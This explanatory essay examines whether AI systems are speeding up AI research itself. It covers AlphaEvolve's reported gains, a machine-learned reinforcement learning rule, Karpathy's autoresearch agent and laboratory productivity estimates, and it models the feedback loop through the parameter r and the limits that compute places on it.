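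Google DeepMind reports in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that its system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method, from 1969, needs 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

The figures for practical savings come from that announcement and from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review one year later. The company or its customers supplied all of them.

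| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Scheduling of work in Google's data centres | 0.7% of worldwide compute recovered |
| A matrix multiplication routine used by Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a program that computes attention | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Data written by Google's Spanner database | 20% less for each storage request |
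| Training of a large transformer at the payments company Klarna | Twice as fast |

At Google's scale, 0.7% of all compute is worth a great deal of money. But chips' performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so a 0.7% gain equals only about ten days of hardware progress. A developer would need about 110 improvements of 1% each to triple its training efficiency. Klarna's gain is much larger, perhaps because Google's engineers had already tuned their code heavily.

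### A learning rule that a machine discovered

AlphaEvolve searches with a model whose knowledge stays fixed. A DeepMind team that included David Silver instead used learning to produce a reinforcement learning (RL) rule that no person wrote (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*).

An RL agent normally learns by reducing a loss whose formula people designed. The team replaced that formula with a neural network, which they call a meta-network, that takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first its updates don't help the agents learn.

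A large population of agents then trains with the same meta-network, each in its own game. The program calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, and adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have improved it. After many rounds, the meta-network has become a learning rule that can train new agents in games it was not trained on.

The agents also make extra predictions with no assigned meaning. Under the discovered rule, these predictions came to have uses such as anticipating large rewards.

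The first version, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games and worked on two other collections of games without further changes. A second version, Disco103, was learned from those collections as well. The rule improved with more games, more varied games and more experience, and it matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. Five years earlier, Oh's *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* had presented a rule that was learned only in toy environments but performed respectably on Atari.

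This is the closest example so far of what Sutton recommends, since more compute and experience produced a better learning algorithm. But people still chose the games and designed the discovery process. The evidence also comes entirely from games, so nobody can use it to calculate a gain in compute efficiency for language models.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy tried a simpler approach on nanochat in his autoresearch project of March 2026. An AI agent edits the training code, trains a model for five minutes and checks the loss on held-out text. It keeps the change only if the loss has fallen.

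Karpathy reported that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. One corrected his oversight, a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention too diffuse. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model, and the changes also helped a 24-layer one. Together, the changes cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a saving of 11%.

That is a useful result for two days without human work. The previous improvement on the same leaderboard came from switching to another text collection and saved 27%. If the agent was allowed to edit only the training code, it could not have found that improvement. Transfer from 12 layers to 24 is also a mild test compared with transfer to a frontier model, where many speedrun ideas have failed.

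### What the laboratories report

Anthropic tests its models on speeding up code that trains a small language model. It reports that Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's researchers that Claude made them four times as productive, and a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

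Overall progress has sped up far less. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. METR's later estimates are that progress accelerated 1.9-fold and that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Together, these imply that AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold, though the uncertainty range includes a doubling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also states that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

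### Why a large gain on one test need not speed up the whole

AlphaEvolve made a routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by only 1%. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have taken up about 5% of the total. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the routine instantaneous, training would have become only about 5% shorter.

Suppose a research project takes 50 hours of programming and 50 hours of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the programming 52 times as fast, the project takes about 51 hours instead of 100. A second 52-fold improvement would save less than an hour. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because speeding up one part of the work helps little once the other part takes up most of the time.

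Some parts, such as the share of a chip's capacity that the software uses, also have limited room to improve. A 52-fold gain is possible only on code that started out far from its limit, and an agent can't repeat that gain on the same code.

Finally, agents do best where a test is quick and cheap. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, contrasts pre-training with elicitation, which means getting better results from a finished model through better prompts and harnesses. An agent can test a new prompt in minutes. Finding out whether a change to pre-training will work at full size takes much longer and costs much more.

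METR let AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun and measured how quickly they ran out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply but roughly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may get further.

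### The feedback argument

Agents could still transform the field if their improvements made the next agents better at research. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more of these systems, or more capable ones, which then find further improvements. But researchers usually find the easiest ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work.

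The parameter *r* measures which effect is stronger. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With *r* = 2, doubling that effort would make algorithms four times as efficient. Efficiency is proportional to *S*^*r*, where *S* is cumulative research effort.

To double efficiency once more, researchers have to multiply *S* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But if research effort per month is proportional to efficiency, it has doubled in the meantime, so the next doubling takes

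2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long as the last. With *r* = 0.7, that is 2.69/2, or 1.35, and progress slows down. With *r* = 1.3 it is 1.70/2, or 0.85, and progress speeds up. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take:

| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Third | 22 months | 12 months | 9 months |
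| Fourth | 29 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Fifth | 39 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 9.9 years | 5 years | 3.7 years |

If *r* stayed at 1.3 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than seven years. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall eventually. The practical question is how far efficiency would rise before then.

Progress doesn't have to slow down in practice when the value is below 1, because people can add more chips and researchers from outside the loop. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if enough additional work happens in parallel.

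Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. If both triple every year, *r* is 1. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. They assume that efficiency triples every year, but Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks that figure is too low. His best guess is a factor of ten, which alone would multiply *r* by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

### The compute objection

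Those estimates attribute all past gains in efficiency to research effort. If most of the gains came from methods such as the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, they were partly due to larger training runs. Forethought found that at constant compute, efficiency doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. An estimate of 1.3 based on the faster rate would then fall to 1.3 × 7/13 = 0.7, which would move it from the table's accelerating column to the slowing one. Even 0.7 may be too high, since most of the gain at constant compute came from the one-off switch to transformers.

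Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the training run is too small to benefit from the better algorithms.

Compute also limits how many ideas researchers can test. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." At the prices Magic reports for its training, testing 1,000 ideas would cost about $30 million with runs of 10²² FLOP each and $3 billion with runs of 10²⁴. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips can think of more ideas and choose among them more carefully, but they can't run more large tests.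 Physical limits on chip supply make this constraint hard to relax quickly.

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, consider the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster their research would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers helped almost as much as doubling both, the objection would be much weaker.

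### Replies to the objection

Forethought replies that scale dependence could also make a rapid acceleration more likely. It argues that each level of compute makes new algorithms worth finding, much as the transformer's advantage was small in early experiments and enormous at larger scales. If AI research is automated only after training runs reach 10³² FLOP, the automated researchers may find many good algorithms that nobody could have recognised at 10²⁷ FLOP. Good ideas are also easier to spot in larger runs; for example, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

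This is a sound reason not to extrapolate the slow progress at small scale to much larger scales. But it gives no reason to expect that there are many undiscovered algorithms, and testing them would still take compute. If compute stays fixed after automation, researchers would also run out of new ideas at that level of compute without reaching the next level.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have found scale-dependent methods because growing compute made those methods worth looking for. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would look for methods that make better use of small runs. The Slowrun contest offers some support, since its entrants got more out of a fixed amount of text with only slightly more compute. Their larger gains took far more compute, though, so overcoming one constraint through research can still require much more of another resource.

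Ho considers two ways around the bottleneck. Automated researchers might find large improvements that work equally well at every scale, but he doubts this is easy, because people have looked for them for years. Better data is the more promising way. If much of the past progress came from data, AI systems could perhaps keep improving by designing better tasks for RL, which don't necessarily require larger training runs. This seems most plausible in mathematics and coding, where programs can check the answers. Ho concludes that a software-driven explosion is less likely than he had thought, but he still sees about a 15% chance of an extreme version, in which efficiency rises 100,000-fold in a year.

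### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The condition *r* > 1 assumes that doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate this link from data. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more people or chips from outside.

They start with *r* = 1, because both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. Ten times the research then gives ten times the efficiency, which adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 15 points have to make research at least ten times as productive, so each point has to have the same effect as roughly 15% more research effort.

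For the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model hardly helped researchers at all, and take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 at face value. Spread over 16 points, a factor of 4 is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken nearly a twelvefold gain. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, although it appears to be getting stronger.

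The same figures show why *r* is not enough by itself. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and each point raises research effort by 9%, so effort grows by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2. The loop would therefore need an *r* of about 1.8, and 1.3 would still be too low.

The conclusion depends heavily on that starting value. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. If *r* is 0.7, the threshold rises to about 22%. The 9% estimate is an average over more than a year, so it probably understates the effect of the newest models. But it is based on survey answers that probably overstate the effect of all the models.

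In a July 2026 note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (METR, 2026) call the calibration "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
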